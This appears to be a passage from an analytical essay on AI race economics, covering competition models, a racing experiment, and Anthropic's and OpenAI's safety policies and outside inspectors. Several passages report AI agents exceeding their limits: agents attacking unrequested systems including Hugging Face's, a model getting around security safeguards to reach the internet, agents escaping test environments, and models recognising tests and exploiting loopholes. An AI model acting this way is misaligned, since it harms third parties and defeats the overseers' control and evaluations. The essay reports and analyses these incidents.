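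The prize accounts for less of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule than that calculation suggests. Removing the prize first closes 91% of this gap, but removing it once developers count all the danger they create closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

One careful developer has a limited effect alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Better safety research also leads developers to speed up, which offsets some of its benefit. If it became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up. Gan therefore expects safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in a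 voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race.

Copying has a different effect in Gan's model than in Tsoy's. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

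Having fewer competitors also lowers the risk in this model. Two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95% and face an 81% chance. But the model leaves out one way competition could encourage care. It assumes that customers bring in no money during the race, so a developer cannot lose sales by supplying unreliable AI.

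### An experiment with people who fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company that develops a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe.

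From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

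Players chose Unsafe equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers had expected players to be more careful at the higher maximum, and had expected their attitude to risk to affect what they chose.

The rival's behaviour better predicted whether a player chose Unsafe. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 1.8 times as high, which would turn an even chance into about 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn an even chance into about 57%.

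This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The researchers looked for the effect of falling behind only after their planned tests had failed. The effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

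The rules also allow an explanation that doesn't involve fear. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points at almost no risk. In a real race, a developer that is far behind could still be harmed by a disaster its own technology caused.

The prize also made small risks attractive. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe round carried only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points.

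### Why the models disagree

The most important assumption is who bears the harm. Tsoy's deployers spend on safety because accidents cost them money. If they paid only a tenth of the cost of preventable accidents and outsiders paid the rest, they would want about 78% less safety data (with β at 0.5). Competition would not make up for the reduction, because their rivals would be saving money in the same way. The developers in the race models lose their own profits in a disaster, which can be enough to slow them down, but they ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted any of those losses.

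Visibility matters in two ways. Ordinary errors have to be traceable to the deployer, as with driverless cars. In a race, developers have to see each other's progress, because a firm that slows down needs to know its rival is slowing down too. Accident reports help with ordinary errors but might reveal little about an unreleased model.

Tsoy also assumes that safety work does not delay a product or make it less useful, so a safer firm has lower costs and loses no sales. In the race models, caution takes time, so a cautious developer loses its lead. Either assumption can fit the same company, depending on the safety check. A test that runs overnight hardly delays a release, but a six-month safety study could let a rival release first.

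Finally, the models differ in how much the winner takes. In the two-firm example, the firm that falls behind on safety still earns 35% of the profit. If the prize in Gan's model were half as sensitive to speed, racing developers would use 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would use 95%, and the chance would rise to 81%.

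Oversight may concentrate the gains from AI, but expecting concentrated gains can also reduce oversight. If developers believe that whoever finishes first will take nearly all the gains, each has a reason to skip any check that takes time, even if customers would have paid for the result. An AI provider can face pressure at the same time from deployers that want a reliable model and from rivals that may release a more capable one first.

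## Anthropic and OpenAI: rewards for control against pressure for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both have customers who want reliable AI and rivals who may release a more capable model first. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his company wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. But he also asks the whole industry to slow down, and most of his plan relies on agreements and governments instead of competition.

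### What customers pay for

A business that uses AI agents has good reason to want some control over them, because it bears the loss if, for example, an agent deletes its customer records. AI providers therefore sell tools such as logs of an agent's actions and permissions that limit what it can reach. Tsoy's model predicts this kind of demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, similarly warns that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

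Some safeguards protect people other than the customer from severe risks. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. They don't improve the contract summaries a bank gets from Claude. Some customers may even find them a nuisance, since Anthropic lets certain trusted users work without them.

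Suppose a model without such a safeguard brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $50 million of damage a year on average, so it is well worth having if it costs $20 million. But a customer that would suffer one millionth of the damage gains only $50 a year, whichever provider it buys from, so it has no reason to pay the careful provider more.

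| Type of control | Who mainly benefits | Will customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and permissions for AI agents | The customer | Yes, if errors are costly |
| Fewer wrong answers | The customer | Yes |
| Filters against weapons requests | Everyone | Hardly |
| Protection against theft of the model | The provider and everyone else | Only for the part that also protects their own data |
| Slower development of more capable models | Everyone | No, if a rival offers a better model sooner |

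Sales figures cannot separate these kinds of demand. For example, Anthropic (2026) has announced that the accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees, but KPMG could have chosen Claude for its security, its skill, its price or all three. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. That is consistent with careful companies prospering, but comparing two companies gives even weaker evidence than comparing the four driverless-car developers. A better test would be to have customers choose between two models that differ only in how well they protect other people.

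### Rewards from recruits and investors

Amodei's best evidence for a reward concerns employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that the same "sometimes" happens with customers.

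Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then misjudge what matters to recruits. Even if recruits are sincere, the pressure on rivals works only for practices that outsiders can see and skilled staff care about.

The race to the top also makes it hard for Anthropic to earn a lasting premium, because the strategy succeeds only if rivals copy it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The public may gain from this, but a company can't charge extra for a practice that all its main rivals have adopted.

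Investors appeared to reward caution on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, so there was little record of how much they normally moved.

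The rise has other possible explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed. The shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement (Nolan, 2026), so more than half of the day's gain came later, when the delay was no longer news. OpenAI's leaders also published their own proposals for limits on AI that day, and investors may have expected a joint slowdown to be good for both companies. The rise is fair evidence that investors did not punish a short delay, but weak evidence that they will pay more for shares in a company because it takes more care over safety.

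Criticism of Anthropic's safety record did not keep investors away either. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters. Anthropic still raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

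### How Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, relied on "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would need stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records eight revisions since then. The table lists the main changes to how much the policy requires.

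| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three; fewer fixed rules for tests | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause when safeguards fall behind | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and, in some cases, outside review |
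| April 2026 | | A trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review |
| July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it leaves something out of a public report |

Competition does not explain every change. Anthropic says assessments every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It excluded theft by insiders from the security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect, which looks convenient. The company says the main danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger.

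The change in February 2026 has a clearer link to competition. A company statement quoted by Firstpost gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for dropping the pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of pressure it expected, before the promise had been tested.

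How much this matters depends on how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, says that the company could always revise its policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

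*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic says it put these in place alone and at a reasonable cost. So competition has affected the company's promises about future, more expensive safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments it finds reasonable itself instead of firm barriers to release. He still thinks it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to break it quietly later.

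### Commitments that depend on rivals

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay its models in some situations, depending on what its competitors do. These commitments apply to models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
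| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | None to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The policy binds Anthropic least in the last situation, where a race would put the most pressure on it. The first situation may seldom occur, because Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second resembles the earlier example of two developers who each prefer to be careful if the other is. It works only if Anthropic can tell how careful its rivals are, and the company admits it will often have to guess.

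OpenAI similarly said in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Such clauses have a reasonable purpose, since a safeguard does less good if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But they let the least careful company influence the others' standards. If three developers each promise to be careful only while the other two are, a single careless release can free all three from their promises.

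### Testing at twice the speed

Faster development also leaves less time for checks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It estimated that their performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. At that rate, the models improve on such tasks about as much in six months as they previously did in a year. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy partly allows for the faster progress by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

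Developers can't speed up some tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore spend longer on testing and still miss a dangerous ability.

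Automation can help with other checks. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the outsiders' discoveries were a demanding benchmark. When AI speeds up checking as well as development, being careful slows a company down less.

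### Two resignations and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

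If good practices attract staff, as Amodei says, bad ones should drive staff away. Two departures are a small loss for companies that hire thousands of people. They may matter more as information about the companies, because Coxon had worked at both and Robinson knew how OpenAI reported on its safety. But the two men's views are not measurements of risk, and colleagues who disagreed with them had less reason to speak publicly.

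Amodei published his call to slow down a few days after Coxon left. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

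His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as an employee would have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some. If customers and investors paid enough for caution, each developer would slow down for its own profit and the second step would be unnecessary. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no company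 could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Critics see a commercial motive in the call for a slowdown. Karpf notes that the company in the lead made it while preparing to sell shares. Slowing everyone down would help that company stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. But support for a slowdown also came from people with less to gain from Anthropic's lead, including the heads of rival companies and more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter. Amodei could also be right about the danger even if he profits from a slowdown.

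### What each company did alone

Both companies have slowed down though no law required it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company has selfish reasons to stop then, because a model it cannot contain could damage the company's systems. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

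Anthropic's delay was also an early test of its looser policy. On 10 November, the company said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is a doubling of the normal pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to AI. Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Crossing a threshold could have obliged it to stop training under the old policy until it had adequate safeguards, but the new policy gave it more discretion. It chose to wait twenty days after the filing.

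How much of its lead a company loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, or none of it if the rival slowed down for six weeks too. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than a promise would be, though Anthropic may also want better security for commercial reasons.

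Amodei's proposals give a rough measure of how much a company will slow down without a law requiring it. He wants a law that makes developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long. Part of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new method. The rest suggests how much care Anthropic thinks it can take while its rivals are free to go faster.

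Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. If so, this shows that a company can choose to be careful at its own expense, not that the market rewards care. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, since Anthropic has made some such sacrifices and failed to make others. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it may find these sacrifices harder to defend, although the shareholders' first reaction was friendly.

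### Inspectors inside the companies

Customers can't reward care they can't see, so both companies have begun to give outside assessors access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

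Companies that submit to inspection could in principle earn a premium. Catalini and colleagues worry that careful suppliers will leave a market where buyers can't tell them from careless ones. A trusted inspector could solve this problem if its findings differed between companies and buyers acted on them. But OpenAI announced its agreements about a month after Anthropic did, and METR works with both. Since a rival can quickly bring in inspectors too, a company could stay ahead only by getting better results.

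Inspection results may not have the effect that inspectors intend. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as before is a warning to anyone who fears that safety work can't keep up, but it may also give investors a reason to buy shares. A rise in the share price after an inspection would not prove that the market values oversight, because investors might be responding to evidence of greater capability.

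Disclosing failures can also bring penalties. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The threat of an investigation gives developers a reason to contain their agents, but it could also make them less willing to disclose the next failure, as the threat to Cruise's permits may have done. Failures are harder to hide when inspectors work inside a company and can publish independently.

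Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments risk acting too early with measures that don't work or too late to prevent harm. Customers face a similar difficulty. If more than 100 experts cannot say with confidence how large the severe risks are, a purchasing department can hardly tell which of two models is safer for the rest of the world. The lack of a visible premium for such safety could therefore mean either that buyers don't care about it or that they would pay for it but can't reliably compare models.

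### Who can afford to be inspected

Much of the cost of this oversight is fixed. Suppose 100 safety specialists cost $1 million each a year in pay and computing, or $100 million in total. That is about 0.12% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in November, but 10% of the funds raised by a newcomer with $1 billion. The newcomer could hire fewer people, but it would still need someone to build the tests, keep the logs and answer inspectors' questions.

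A small developer needs less oversight if its models are less capable. Anthropic recommends that rules spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and most of its own strictest measures apply only to very capable models. The burden of oversight would fall mainly on a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, the kind of company that could reduce concentration.

Shared inspectors could lower that barrier, as insurers' inspectors did for small factories with steam boilers. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. If the government paid for the tests, a newcomer would not need a large safety department to prove that its model was acceptable. But the rule could add to the advantage of developers that already have such departments if each had to pay for its own tests.

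Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation that has set out five levels of security against the theft of AI models. RAND describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from the national security community. Even the richest developer would therefore probably need a government's help, and the government could choose which companies to help.
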